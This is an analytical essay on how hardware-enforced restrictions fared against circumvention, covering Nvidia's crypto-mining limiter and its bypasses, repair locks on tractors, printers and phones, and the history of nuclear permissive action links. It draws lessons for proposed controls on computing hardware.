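The RTX 3060 went on sale on 25 February 2021. Less than three weeks later, two German hardware sites found that the card mined at full speed with driver 470.05, a test version that Nvidia had released to developers. Nvidia said it had included internal development code by mistake, and withdrew the driver.

The handshake had worked as designed, because it checked that Nvidia had signed the driver, and Nvidia had. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*, noted that the driver had no expiry date, so miners who had a copy could use it indefinitely. Sony can press PlayStation owners to update by requiring new firmware for new games, but a card used only for mining does not need a newer driver. Some protection remained because the driver was for Windows, while large mining operations preferred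 Linux. The driver also still checked the width of the card's connection to the computer, since mining rigs often attach many cards through narrow connections.

Nvidia could not correct the cards already sold, so it changed the ones it was still making. Revised RTX 3060s shipped in mid-May, and versions of the RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti with the limiter followed late that month, labelled "Lite Hash Rate" (LHR). Their firmware rejected drivers older than a set version. The leaked driver exceeded that minimum, but according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA RTX 3080 Ti, 3060 LHR Tested in Cryptomining Workloads* (2021), the revised 3060 also had a new device identifier that earlier drivers would not recognise. In the test it reported, the revised card mined at about 21 MH/s from the start, whereas the original had begun at 40 MH/s and slowed only after the driver detected mining.

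This second version held mining to half speed for less than three months. Wccftech dates the change to August 2021, when a mining program called NBMiner recovered about 70% of full speed on Windows and Linux with Nvidia's latest drivers. Liu calculated in *NBMiner Partially Cracks Nvidia Anti-Mining Limiter, Restores 70% Performance* that an RTX 3060 Ti, which Nvidia had cut from about 60 MH/s to half that, could now reach 41 MH/s. Another program, T-Rex, used the remaining 30% of the card's capacity to mine a second currency at the same time.

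On 7 May 2022 NiceHash, a company that makes mining software, announced a complete bypass of the limiter. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's LHR Limiter Has Fallen, But Gamers Shouldn't Worry* tested it on an RTX 3080 Ti, whose mining speed rose from 77 MH/s to around 109 MH/s. The bypass worked only on Windows at first, and PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked* reported mixed results from users of other cards. Earlier "unlockers" had included malware aimed at miners.

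Two cards released in 2022, the RTX 3050 and a 12-gigabyte RTX 3080, had a third version of the limiter that NiceHash's program could not at first get past. Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB* reported that the program soon reached 90% of full mining speed on those cards too.

Ethereum stopped paying miners on 15 September 2022, when it moved to a system that needs no guessing. The following month Nvidia released driver 522.25, which removed the limiter. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022) noted that the release notes did not mention the change and interpreted it as an attempt to clear old stock. PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022) called that explanation implausible because hardly any miners were left to buy the cards. In PC Gamer's test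 on Ethereum Classic, a smaller currency with a nearly identical algorithm, the new driver raised an RTX 3080 Ti's speed from 75 to 103 MH/s, but mining with it still lost money.

### The theft of Nvidia's source code

Someone stole the limiter's source code. Nvidia discovered an intrusion on 23 February 2022 and confirmed a week later that the attacker had taken employees' credentials and company data, according to IT Pro's *Nvidia confirms data breach as hackers make additional demands* (2022). A group called Lapsus$ claimed to have a terabyte of files and demanded that Nvidia remove the limiter from its cards, which Sophos called an unusual ransom demand. The group later demanded that Nvidia also make its drivers open source.

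SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia Hacked* reported that the files Lapsus$ released included the source code for Nvidia's gaming and data-centre drivers. It also reported that the group had built a driver without the limiter and offered it for $10, then raised the price to $1 million. Lapsus$ told its followers that it would not publish a bypass because it might ruin people's cards, but that a competent developer could make one from the leaked code. PC Gamer wrote in May that Lapsus$ seemed not to have released a bypass before the police arrested several suspected members.

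NiceHash's bypass came about ten weeks after the theft. Mann (2022) wrote in *Miners rejoice, gamers despair as NiceHash announces 100% LHR unlock* that the company had not explained its method, presumably to keep Nvidia from fixing the flaw. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the leaked code helped.

Rohlf had warned that a state trying to defeat an export control could target a chip maker's source code. Lapsus$ needed far fewer resources than a state has. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023), a US government inquiry, described Lapsus$ as a loosely organised group that included several juveniles. The group got into companies by using stolen passwords, hijacking phone numbers and bribing employees, and the inquiry found no use of previously unknown software flaws.

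### What half a card's speed was worth

Take an RTX 3060 Ti that mines at 60 MH/s without the limiter and 30 with it. Removing the limiter recovers 30 MH/s. What that brought in each day depended on Ethereum's price and on how many other people were mining:

| Date | Daily income per MH/s | Value of 30 MH/s per day |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-May 2021 (peak) | $0.28 | $8.40 |
| November 2021 | $0.082 | $2.45 |
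| 10 January 2022 | $0.047 | $1.40 |
| Mid-2022 | $0.014 | $0.42 |

The first figure comes from The Cryptonomist and the next two from Tom's Hardware's *Ethereum Drops 22% in Value Over the Past Week* (2022). The last follows from PC Gamer's *It's now 'more cost-effective to turn off the mining rig'*, which reported that a card running at 130 MH/s earned $1.80 a day.

In 2021 almost all of the recovered income was profit, because throttling a card saved little electricity. The revised RTX 3060 drew 119 watts at 21 MH/s, and Tom's Hardware later listed the same model at 110 watts while mining at 34 MH/s.

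By mid-2022, electricity took a larger share of mining revenue. An RTX 3060 Ti drawing 120 watts uses 2.88 kilowatt-hours a day, which cost about 42 cents at the average US price given in HotHardware's *Crypto Crashed So Hard It May No Longer Be Profitable To Mine*. At full speed, the card earned 83 cents a day. At half speed, if it drew the same power, it would have earned only enough to pay for its electricity.

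NiceHash therefore fully bypassed the limiter when doing so added little profit per card. Tom's Hardware put an RTX 3080 Ti's profit at about $3.50 a day in May 2022, and roughly a dollar of that came from the final increase in hash rate, from 77 to 109 MH/s. But NiceHash only had to find the bypass once, and every user could then download it.

### Recognising work is harder than checking a signature

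A signature check gives a definite result, but mining has no signature to check. The limiter has to detect mining from a program's behaviour, which the program's author can change.

A limiter can also make mistakes in both directions. If it is strict enough to catch every miner, it may slow down some games. Suppose, with invented figures, that ten million people play for two hours a day and the limiter misjudges one hour in 10,000. It would spoil 2,000 hours of play every day for people who were not mining. Reviewers found no such errors with LHR, and Smith had not seen it trigger in anything except mining. To avoid these errors, a vendor has to let the limiter tolerate some activity that resembles mining, and miners can exploit that tolerance.

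Miners could also tell when the limiter had acted, because their hash rate fell immediately. They could change the program and run it again until they found the highest speed that didn't trigger the limiter. NBMiner's developer recommended running at 68% because that setting had been the most stable in tests. This kind of trial and error doesn't help someone forge a digital signature, because a failed attempt shows only that it failed.

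Ethereum mining was unusually easy to recognize because the network would reject any result that came from a different algorithm, so every mining program had to read memory in more or less the same way. Programmers have much more freedom in how they arrange most other computations, including the AI workloads that some proposals would restrict. The limiter also slowed mining for only a few currencies with similar algorithms and left others at full speed.

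### Did gamers get more cards?

Nvidia's stated aim for the limiter was to make GeForce cards less attractive to miners, and it had some success for about a year, though it did not make mining on them impossible. An RTX 3060 Ti bought in late May 2021 lost 30 MH/s for about 80 days, and then 19 MH/s for about 265 days until NiceHash's bypass. Assuming a miner earned a steady 5 cents per MH/s each day, the lost income was about $120 in the first period and $250 in the second. The total of around $370 is close to the card's list price of $399.

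It's much harder to find an effect on what gamers paid. The RTX 3060 launched with the limiter at a list price of $329, but its average eBay price in late March 2021 was $931, according to Tom's Hardware's *eBay Historical GPU Prices 2023* (2023). Nvidia had already released its faulty driver by then, so this is not a clean test of the limiter. TechSpot (2021) found that RTX 3060 Ti prices fell 6% that August, apparently because more LHR cards had arrived. The RTX 3070 also had the limiter by then, but its price rose more than that of any other current Nvidia card.

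Prices moved much further when mining income changed. According to TechPowerUp, the RTX 3090, which never had the limiter, lost 32% of its eBay price in the weeks after Ethereum's May 2021 peak, compared with 25% for the RTX 3080 and 3070. Tom's Hardware's *Graphics Card Prices Slid Another 14% in June, Down 57% Since January* (2022) describes a second, larger fall in the first half of 2022, when mining became unprofitable and bypasses for the limiter were already complete or nearly complete. If the limiter had been holding prices down, they should have risen once miners could bypass it.

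Miners could also use cards that had no limiter, including AMD's cards and every GeForce card sold before late May 2021 except the RTX 3060. In January 2022 an AMD RX 6800 made $2.64 a day, slightly more than an RTX 3080 with its limiter partly bypassed. The Cryptonomist reported that the Ethereum network's total hash rate had doubled since the previous June, from 480 to 970 million MH/s. Some of that growth came from machines restarting elsewhere after China banned mining, but the limiter didn't stop people from adding capacity.

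Few miners switched to CMPs, the cards Nvidia made for them. The fastest of the four CMPs that Nvidia announced in February 2021 reached 86 MH/s at 320 watts, compared with 98 MH/s at 224 watts for an ordinary RTX 3080, according to AnandTech's *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware*. In May 2021, Nvidia forecast $400 million in CMP sales for the next quarter (*NVDA Q1 2022 Earnings Call*). Finance Magnates' *Nvidia Financial Report Released, Strong Results, -77% in Crypto Mining Chips Revenue* reported that quarterly sales had dropped from $105 million to $24 million by early 2022.

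The limiter may have led some miners to buy fewer GeForce cards, and some gamers may have got the cards those miners didn't buy. Nobody outside Nvidia has the sales records that would show this, and Nvidia may not know either. Nvidia said in its *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2022 Results* that nearly all the desktop GeForce cards it was shipping from that generation had the limiter, and that it had "limited visibility" into how much mining affected demand.

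## Restrictions on repair and supplies: tractors, printers and paired parts

Nvidia dropped its mining limiter when hardly any mining was left. Makers of tractors, printers and phones have also given up restrictions, but usually because customers complained and regulators or legislators took their side.

Three designs for restricting repair and supplies are common. A tractor repair may need a final step using software that only an authorised dealer has. An ink cartridge carries a chip that has to identify itself to the printer. A phone stores the serial numbers of its original screen and battery and compares them with those of the installed parts at start-up. All three designs protect income that a manufacturer or its dealers earn after the sale.

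### Tractors and dealer software

Small computers called electronic control units run a modern tractor's engine and many of its other systems. A mechanic needs software to read their fault codes, and often has to program a replacement unit before it will work. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, and several states sued John Deere over this software in January 2025. The FTC's *Amended Complaint* (2025) describes two versions. Dealers had Full-Function Service ADVISOR, which could do every electronic repair. Farmers and independent mechanics could license only Customer Service ADVISOR, which lacked many key functions and cost $3,160 a year, according to 404 Media's *FTC Sues John Deere Over Its Repair Monopoly*.

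A farmer could therefore buy the right part, fit it correctly and still have a machine that didn't work. A dealer's technician had to activate the part with firmware that Deere had made for that machine's serial number, according to *High Availability Farming* by the Repair Association, which campaigns for repair laws. Farmers also complained of "limp mode". iFixit's *Deere Promised Farmers the Right to Repair. Can We Trust Them* describes this as a nonfunctional state that a machine could get stuck in after a repair until it received a manufacturer's code.

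By March 2017 some farmers were getting round the dealers by installing software cracked in Eastern Europe and traded on paid, invitation-only forums, according to Vice's *Why American Farmers Are Hacking Their Tractors With Ukrainian Firmware*. The Western Producer's *Tractor hacking new underground revolution* (2018) reported that Vice's reporter joined one forum for $25 and found dozens of discussions among farmers, along with licence-key generators, designs for connecting cables and copies of Deere's Service Advisor. One copy of such a program can service many machines, so the leak came close to a class break.

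Some of the same tools could also change a machine's speed limit, and Service Advisor could alter the recorded engine hours, which would let a dishonest seller pass off a worn tractor as a newer one. Deere therefore had reasons besides revenue to control who used its software. But the FTC alleged that the company's public arguments about safety and pollution were a pretext, and in its complaint quoted a dealer who called environmental compliance "the magic bullet to kill Right to Repair Legislation".

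At the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2022, a hacker called Sick Codes showed that he could take full control of two widely used Deere touchscreens, the 2630 and 4240. The Drive's *Hacker Gains Access to Tractor Diagnostics With New John Deere Hack* reports that he first made the screens treat him as a certified dealer, which gave him access to the diagnostic logs. He then wired small processors into the circuitry and gained root access, which is full control of the operating system.

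Accounts differ on how far the hack reached into the tractor. Farm Equipment's *6 Things Dealers Need to Know* (2022), citing Wired, reported that it gave control of several tractor models through their displays. Hackaday's *Did You See A John Deere Tractor Cracked At DEF CON* (2022) pointed out that Sick Codes had apparently worked on screens in a laboratory, so he might have broken into only the interface. Either way, an owner would have had to modify a circuit board, which is much more trouble than running a leaked program on a laptop.

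### Stolen machines in Ukraine

Deere machines can also receive commands over the mobile network. In the spring of 2022 Russian troops took farm equipment worth nearly $5 million from a Deere dealer in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol. CNN reported that some of it travelled more than 700 miles to Chechnya, where the thieves could not start the machines because somebody had locked them remotely. The thieves had apparently begun looking for people in Russia who could bypass the lock. It is unclear whether they succeeded, but they could sell the machines for parts either way.

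The lock had three advantages that a restriction on a lawful owner lacks: the dealer wanted it to work, the machines' location revealed the theft, and the thieves had not prepared for it. Someone who expected a remote command could disconnect the modem first. But a combine is valuable mainly at harvest time, so even a lock that held for only a few months might have deprived the thieves of a season's use.

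### Printers that test their cartridges

Printer makers often sell the printer cheaply and earn their profit on ink or toner, much as console makers do with games. The chip on a cartridge protects that income. In a typical design, the chip and the printer share a secret. The printer sends the chip a number, the chip combines it with the secret and returns the result, and the printer checks it. The chip may also record how much ink has been used, so that the printer treats a refilled cartridge as empty.

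Lexmark sold some toner cartridges at a discount to customers who agreed to return the empties only to Lexmark. If another company refilled one, the printer rejected it. By late 2002 Static Control, an American supplier to refilling companies, was selling a chip that made the printer accept refilled cartridges. Lexmark sued that December and eventually lost its copyright claims. Apex Technology, a Chinese company that bought Static Control in 2015, led the group that bought Lexmark in 2016.

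HP could respond to such chips even after selling the printer. A compatible chip only has to pass the printer's current checks, so a firmware update can add a test that genuine chips pass and existing copies fail. Sky had done the same to cloned pay-TV cards in the 1990s. Like the pirates, the makers of compatible cartridges responded with new chips.

On 13 September 2016, many HP OfficeJet printers began rejecting cartridges that had worked the day before. The cause was firmware that owners had installed earlier and that was apparently set to activate on that date. After an outcry, HP apologised on 28 September for communicating poorly and promised an optional update to remove the check. HP released the update in October, so printers that received it were restricted for about a month. In a 2018 settlement, HP agreed to pay $1.5 million and to leave the check, which it calls Dynamic Security,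 off the affected models.

HP kept Dynamic Security on other printers. Another American lawsuit, over a November 2020 update, ended in 2025 when HP agreed to let owners of certain laser printers decline such updates. Customers received no damages. HP also allows refilled cartridges that still have their original HP chip, so refillers have a legal business and less reason to try to bypass the check.

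### Parts matched to one phone

When a manufacturer pairs parts, the phone checks their serial numbers. If it finds an unfamiliar one, it may show a warning or switch off a feature, even if the new part is a genuine screen from an identical phone. An authorised repairer uses the manufacturer's software to register the new part.

Apple's best-known early case of pairing parts involved the iPhone's fingerprint sensor. If an independent shop had replaced the sensor, an iOS update could disable the phone entirely, leaving the message "Error 53". Apple had a security reason for pairing the sensor, since a substitute might help someone get past the fingerprint check, but it had much less reason to disable the whole phone. In February 2016, soon after newspapers covered the story, Apple apologised and released software that got the phones working again but left the fingerprint sensor off.

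The iPhone 13, released in September 2021, turned off Face ID, its facial recognition, if a repairer replaced the screen without Apple's software. Independent shops found they could keep Face ID working by moving a chip from the old screen to the new one, a job that needs a microscope and soldering. Apple dropped the restriction in an update that December, less than three months after the phone's release.

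Repairers have other methods for parts that cause milder problems when replaced. An unregistered screen can lose True Tone, which adapts colours to the surrounding light, so shops use a small programmer to copy the original screen's data to the replacement. After a battery replacement, the phone may show a warning and hide the battery's health reading, so some shops attach the old battery's circuit board to a new cell. These methods work repeatedly, but the repairer has to redo the work for each phone and needs an original part with a usable chip or data.

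In 2024 Apple began letting owners register used Apple parts on the phone itself. At the same time it extended its anti-theft lock to parts so that a thief could not easily sell a stolen phone's screen or battery, a use of pairing that few people object to.

### Why owners still pay

The people who want these restrictions gone are mostly farmers, repair shops, offices and households that own the equipment. Few have the skill to break a restriction themselves, but they are a steady market for people who do. The public also sympathizes with them more than with pirates. In the same month as the report on cracked firmware, Danny Kluthe, a Nebraska hog farmer, told his state's legislature that farmers whose equipment breaks down at a critical time can't wait for the dealer.

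That urgency also helps explain why cracked software did not end the dealers' control. A farmer whose combine stops mid-harvest may not want to spend the afternoon judging whether a file from a forum is safe to install on a machine that cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. A repair shop that advertises its services has even more to lose by depending on leaked software. Nearly eight years after the first reports of the trade, the FTC still put the dealers' share of repairs that required the full software at 100%, a figure that evidently leaves out repairs farmers made with unlicensed copies.

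The restriction also affected repairs that didn't need the dealer's software. According to the complaint, farmers often can't tell at the start whether a fault will need it, and some prefer one visit from one mechanic, so they may call the dealer for a job that any competent mechanic could have done.

Printer owners face a smaller version of the same choice. Suppose, with invented figures, that an original cartridge costs $40 and a compatible one $15. The compatible cartridge saves $25 if it works, but if the printer rejects it, the owner has wasted $15 and still has to buy the original. Counting only cartridge prices, the compatible one is worth trying unless the chance of rejection exceeds 62.5%. If a rejection also costs an office $50 in lost time, that threshold falls to about 28%. An occasional rejection at a bad moment may therefore be enough for HP to keep such customers, without blocking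 every compatible cartridge.

A limited official alternative can weaken opposition further. One Deere employee quoted in the complaint expected that very few customers could afford the Customer Service ADVISOR tool, but said that nobody could then accuse Deere of withholding it. The employee added that the tool sharply reduced complaints without hurting the dealers' service business. The FTC also alleged that Deere used the tool and a voluntary agreement with the American Farm Bureau Federation to hold off repair laws.

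### The settlements with Deere

Deere settled two cases in 2026. In the first, a class action by farmers, Deere agreed to a $99 million fund and promised repair tools, with "no finding of wrongdoing", according to Arnold & Porter's *John Deere’s $99 Million Settlement and the Accelerating State Right-to-Repair Landscape* (April 2026). The judge gave preliminary approval on 18 May, according to Paul, Weiss' *FTC Settles Right to Repair Monopolization Case Against Deere*.

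DTN's *Deere Settles Repair Lawsuit for $99M* (2026) quotes an expert's estimate that the overcharges were between $190 million and $387.3 million, so the $99 million fund equals between about a quarter and a half of them. Farm Action's *John Deere Settlement* (2026), a campaign group's guide for farmers, lists up to $45 million in lawyers' fees and $6 million in expenses. If the court awards the maximum, about $48 million remains for more than 200,000 class members, or less than $240 each on average before administrative costs. Farmers who do nothing get no money and still give up the claims the settlement covers.

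The FTC's settlement, announced on 8 July, paid farmers no money, but it went further on access. For ten years, Deere has to offer farmers and independent shops the same repair capabilities as its dealers. The FTC says these include pairing new electronic parts and restarting a machine after an emissions-related shutdown. Deere has until the end of 2026 to comply, and its prices must take account of what farmers and repair shops can afford, according to *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* (2026). Deere also has to make any new tool available to them once more than half of its American dealer locations have it. 404 Media's *Farmers Finally Get a John Deere Right to Repair Agreement* contrasted these terms with Deere's earlier voluntary promises, which had little or no enforcement behind them.

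Deere had called the lawsuit baseless and argued that it could not monopolise repairs because it does not carry them out itself (Raza, 2026, *John Deere owners will get the right to repair their own equipment*). It had already introduced a better tool, PRO Service, in 2025. CropLife's *Smarter Repairs, Less Downtime* gives the price as $195 a year per machine, so a farm with up to 16 machines pays less than it would have for the old, limited program. John Deere's *Access all the tools you need* listed functions that PRO Service still could not perform in mid-2026, including exhaust-treatment overrides and calibration of the engine-hour meter.

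The order gives more people permission to use Deere's software but doesn't require Deere to remove the locks. For most farmers, this permission is probably more useful than a perfect hack, because the tool comes with updates and support and they can use it openly. It has also taken much longer to get. If Deere meets its deadline, farmers will have equivalent tools almost ten years after the first reports of cracked software.

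### Repair laws

Legislators have regulated whole classes of product. In 2024 Oregon became the first American state to ban parts pairing that obstructs repairs, for devices made from 2025 onward, and Colorado passed a similar ban that took effect in 2026. Texas's repair law, in force since 1 September 2026, covers consumer electronics with a wholesale price of at least $50, but Nordqvist (2026), in *Texas repair law expands access to electronics parts and tools*, noted substantial limits on what manufacturers have to supply. The Tech Care Association, a trade group, also reported new laws in Connecticut and Kansas in *Right to Repair in 2026* (2026), its update for repair shops.

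Since 31 July 2026, a European Union directive has forbidden manufacturers from using software, hardware or contract terms to obstruct the repair of listed products, such as phones and washing machines, without a legitimate reason. In *The EU's Right to Repair directive kicks in today*, Cooper (2026) expected the directive to make repairs much easier eventually. Printer owners have gained less from repair laws, because buying ink is not obviously a repair.

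A manufacturer may lose nothing by ignoring a right-to-repair law that nobody enforces. Techdirt's *‘Right To Repair’ State Laws Continue To Surge, But Enforcement Remains Nonexistent* (2026) criticized American states in August for this lack of enforcement. A few days later, Bode (2026) reported the first lawsuits under Colorado's laws, against makers of payment terminals, meeting cameras and digital film equipment. The plaintiff was Acme Revival, which connects customers with repair technicians and had received hundreds of requests from owners.

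## Preventing unauthorised use of nuclear weapons: permissive action links

The permissive action link (PAL) is an American lock for nuclear weapons. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of an official handbook, defines it as a device in or attached to a weapon system that prevents arming or launching until someone enters a prescribed code. A government can keep the code somewhere else and send it only when it wants the weapon used, because a nuclear weapon may sit unused for decades, whereas a tractor or printer has to work every day for the owner it restricts.

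### American warheads at allied bases

By 1960 the United States had stationed nuclear warheads in Europe for its NATO allies' aircraft and missiles to carry in a war. American law required the United States to keep custody of the warheads until a war. Late that year, members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw nuclear weapons for Congress, toured 15 sites in eight countries. Afterwards they called the custody system "fictional".

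President Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, stopped sending warheads to the allies until plans for PALs were under way, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents. The *White House Briefing for Joint Committee on Atomic Energy* (1962) records that about 500 warheads had gone to Europe before the pause and that the Pentagon planned to send roughly 1,000 more. Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defence secretary, told the committee that the new shipments would go ahead before the warheads had PALs.

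On 6 June 1962 Kennedy signed National Security Action Memorandum 160, which ordered locks for all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, including those for American forces. The declassified file, the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), includes advice from his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner. Wiesner listed four possible aims, each technically harder than the last:

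1. stopping a single disturbed person from using a weapon;
2. meeting the legal and political requirements of American control;
3. preventing American or allied troops from using a weapon without permission in a crisis or a battle;
4. making a weapon useless to an organised group or a foreign power that had seized it.

Wiesner thought the available equipment would probably stop a lone individual and would deter troops. He wrote that the fourth aim could not be fully achieved until a weapon could destroy itself when somebody tried to bypass the lock. So from the beginning, the government did not expect a lock alone to keep a state that had captured a weapon from using it.

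### From combination locks to coded switches

The coded switch began as a safety device, according to *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001), a history released with deletions. William Stevens is a former engineer at Sandia, the laboratory that designs much of the non-nuclear part of American nuclear weapons. A missile warhead can carry a sensor that keeps it switched off until the sensor detects the forces of flight. This doesn't work for a demolition charge, which soldiers put in place by hand. Don Wilkes, a Sandia engineer, had invented a switch that responded to a particular series of electrical pulses instead.

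Harold Agnew, of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, heard about the switch in 1960 and then travelled to Europe with the congressional committee as its scientific adviser. He realised that a switch that needed a code could also keep a weapon under American control. Sandia's engineers called this switch a "prescribed action link", but the armed services insisted on "permissive".

The first programme used several kinds of lock. Bombs and longer-range missiles were to have the electromechanical switch, while some weapons that could not easily take it got mechanical combination locks as a stopgap. Wiesner had no hardware to offer for the Davy Crockett, a battlefield weapon too small for the available devices. The work was expected to cost about $23 million and finish by August 1964. In March 1963, the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963)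 put it ahead of other projects.

It took far longer. Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist who has studied PALs using published and declassified documents, found that some American weapons in Greece or Turkey still had no PAL in 1974, and that half of all PALs were still mechanical combination locks in 1981 (*Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, 2004).

Wiesner had recommended building the lock into the electronics of every future weapon. A lock on the outside protects a weapon only until someone removes or bypasses it. Later PALs are inside the weapon's tamper-resistant barrier, so an attacker has to get through the barrier to reach the lock. Bellovin also inferred from the published safety literature that the vital secret is not inside the device, whereas DVD players had to contain their keys, so taking a device apart would not reveal how to arm it.

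Newer PALs also limit guessing. Bellovin reports that recent codes have six or 12 digits and that a weapon permanently disables itself after too many wrong entries. Without a limit, someone with enough time could find a six-digit code by trying every combination. With a hypothetical limit of ten tries, someone guessing at random would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding a six-digit code and a 1 in 100 billion chance of finding a 12-digit one.

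Soldiers could already keep weapons from an enemy by destroying them with explosives just before a position was overrun, following instructions in a 1961 manual. Later systems could disable weapons less violently. In command disablement, a person triggers a mechanism that makes essential parts of the warhead inoperable. An active protection system senses an attempt to reach critical parts and automatically damages or destroys them. According to the Department of Defense, not every American weapon has either system.

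Sandia tested its locks by having people attack them. A National Security Agency facility tried for about two weeks to find the code for a prototype of the first switch, and failed. An engineer from the division that had developed the switch then found a way to defeat it. Stevens thought this suggested that an attacker's close knowledge of the technology might matter more than independence from the designers. From 1963 to 1965 Sandia also paid two outside organisations to look for weaknesses in later designs. Its engineers had no performance standard because nobody had defined which attacks a lock should withstand.

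### Always and never

People in the nuclear weapons programme call their basic requirement the "always/never rule". A weapon must always work when the president orders its use, and never detonate at any other time. The American handbook limits the chance of a premature nuclear detonation before a weapon receives its enabling and arming signals. That chance must not exceed one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, or one in a million in a credible accident, such as a plane crash. The handbook gives no such figure for deliberate misuse, which is harder to estimate than the frequency of lightning strikes because an intruder looks for weaknesses the designers missed.

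A lock makes it harder to guarantee that weapons will "always" work when their use is authorised. Commanders could tolerate one lock in a thousand jamming, which would disable about one missile in a force of 1,000, but they could lose the use of all 1,000 if the message with the codes failed to arrive. Wiesner's memorandum called this a problem of communication and management, which could be simple or very complex depending on who held the codes. To reassure commanders, it pointed out that they could give the code to the American officer guarding the weapon. This would make the weapon as ready to use as it was without the lock, but would also remove the extra control the lock provided.

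The same conflict affected protection against accidents. Stevens describes a bomb deployed in Europe on ageing F-4 aircraft. The aircraft could not send the signal required by one of the bomb's safety devices during flight, so the loading crew had to either send it on the ground or bypass the device. The Air Force chose the bypass, which left the bomb on alert without one of its two main protections against accidental detonation. Stevens had argued that the crew should send the signal as late as was practical.

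Military leaders at first strongly opposed PALs. Some feared that the locks would fail in wartime, and some resented the suggestion that their forces could not be trusted. Bellovin (2025), in *When your security is too secure*, adds that senior generals thought Kennedy too young, inexperienced and liberal, and took his order to install the locks as a sign that he distrusted them. In his account, they changed their minds because the locks let them put small nuclear weapons near the West German border. Soviet troops might have overrun those positions early in a war, but they could not have used the weapons without the codes.

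### The Minuteman codes

The best-known story about PALs concerns a device on the Minuteman missile that may not have been a lock. Minuteman is a long-range missile kept in underground silos in the United States, and the Strategic Air Command (SAC) began deploying it in 1962. The Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) put off a decision on locks until a feasibility report was ready, and SAC later installed them.

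Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s who later campaigned for nuclear disarmament, wrote in *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (2004) that SAC had set the locks to 00000000 so that they would not interfere with a launch order. According to Blair, everyone knew the combination, and the launch checklist required crews to check that only zeros were dialled. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, had believed the locks were working. When Blair told him about the zeros, McNamara asked who had authorised them.

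Bellovin did not dispute that the code was all zeros, but he replied that Blair had confused two devices. A PAL is part of the weapon, whereas the Minuteman lock controlled the missile's launch. Anyone who detached the warhead would have left that lock behind (Bellovin (2004), in *The secret code is 00000000*).

After the House Armed Services Committee asked about press reports of the story, the Air Force denied it, saying that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable a MM ICBM", meaning a Minuteman missile. Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) gives that wording, but Blair quotes the denial as "enable or launch".

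Blair (2015) replied with evidence from the Air Force's manuals. His restated claim was that until 1977 a panel in the launch centre had to read 00000000 before the crew turned their keys. A manual in force from June 1973 gives eight zeros as the panel's normal setting. Its launch checklist includes a step for turning a switch but none for entering a code. In the March 1978 manual's checklist, a crew member has to insert an unlock code first. SAC's declassified history for 1977 explains the change: SAC removed the "launch enable code" from the launch centres, and crews would in future receive a code with the order to fire.

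These documents support Blair's main point, that before 1977 a crew needed no code from outside to unlock its missiles. The Air Force's sentence could still be literally true. According to the 1973 manual, turning the switch made a "secure code" available to the launch equipment, and SAC's history implies that the launch centre already held that code. The zeros may therefore have been the panel's resting position, while a different, stored code unlocked the missiles, though a crew intent on an unauthorised launch would have needed no outside code in either case.

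Bellovin credits Blair's warnings to Congress with getting real codes introduced. But according to SAC's history, SAC wanted to let one of the two crew members sleep on duty, and needed a technical safeguard because the other would be awake alone. In 2024 Air Force Global Strike Command described changing the codes as an annual operation, which one base had just begun to carry out remotely.

### Ukraine's inherited weapons, 1991–1994

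The breakup of the Soviet Union came closest to testing such locks against a capable state. Ukraine was left with about 1,900 strategic warheads, 176 intercontinental missiles and some 40 heavy bombers. It also had several thousand smaller tactical weapons, but these had gone to Russia by May 1992.

Ukraine had far more access and expertise than a thief would. Its government took over administrative command of the missile forces on its territory, and many of the officers who maintained and guarded the missiles swore loyalty to it. One of the Soviet Union's main missile factories was in Dnipropetrovsk, and a firm in Kharkiv had designed missile guidance systems.

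Ukraine had physical possession and administrative command of the weapons, but not operational control. It could not order a launch because the General Staff in Moscow kept the codes, and it would also have needed new targeting data for missiles that the Soviet Union had aimed mostly at the United States. It had no laboratories that designed warheads and no industry to replace those that aged.

An often repeated estimate from the period was that Ukraine could have gained operational control in 12 to 18 months. Other assessments were more doubtful, and a lasting arsenal with its own warhead production would have taken years. Ukraine never carried out such a programme, so the estimate is a forecast rather than an observed time to break. It also assumes that Russia and the United States would have let the work continue. Ukraine agreed in January 1994 to give up the warheads, received security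 assurances in the Budapest Memorandum that December, and sent the last warheads to Russia in 1996.

Even on the shorter estimate, a lock could be useful, because a year's delay would have given other governments time to bargain with Kyiv, threaten it or offer compensation. But if that estimate was roughly right, the codes alone would not have kept the weapons from Ukraine permanently.

### Why no public defeat is known

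Nobody has publicly demonstrated bypassing the PAL on a real weapon. Bellovin concluded that early models were difficult but possible to bypass, and that the newest did not appear to be. However, he has never had a security clearance, and he ended his talk by saying he still knew nothing definite about how PALs work.

PALs have never been on sale, so an attacker cannot buy several to practise on, as console hackers do with consoles. Someone who stole a locked weapon would probably have only that one, which might disable itself after a few mistakes, and no technical documents.

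They would also have very little time. The Department of Defense manual *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) says that these measures "prevent or delay" unauthorised use. Delay is enough if soldiers are on their way. A lock that would take experts a week to defeat can do its job if the guards recover the weapon within a day, but the same lock on a games console would count as a failure.

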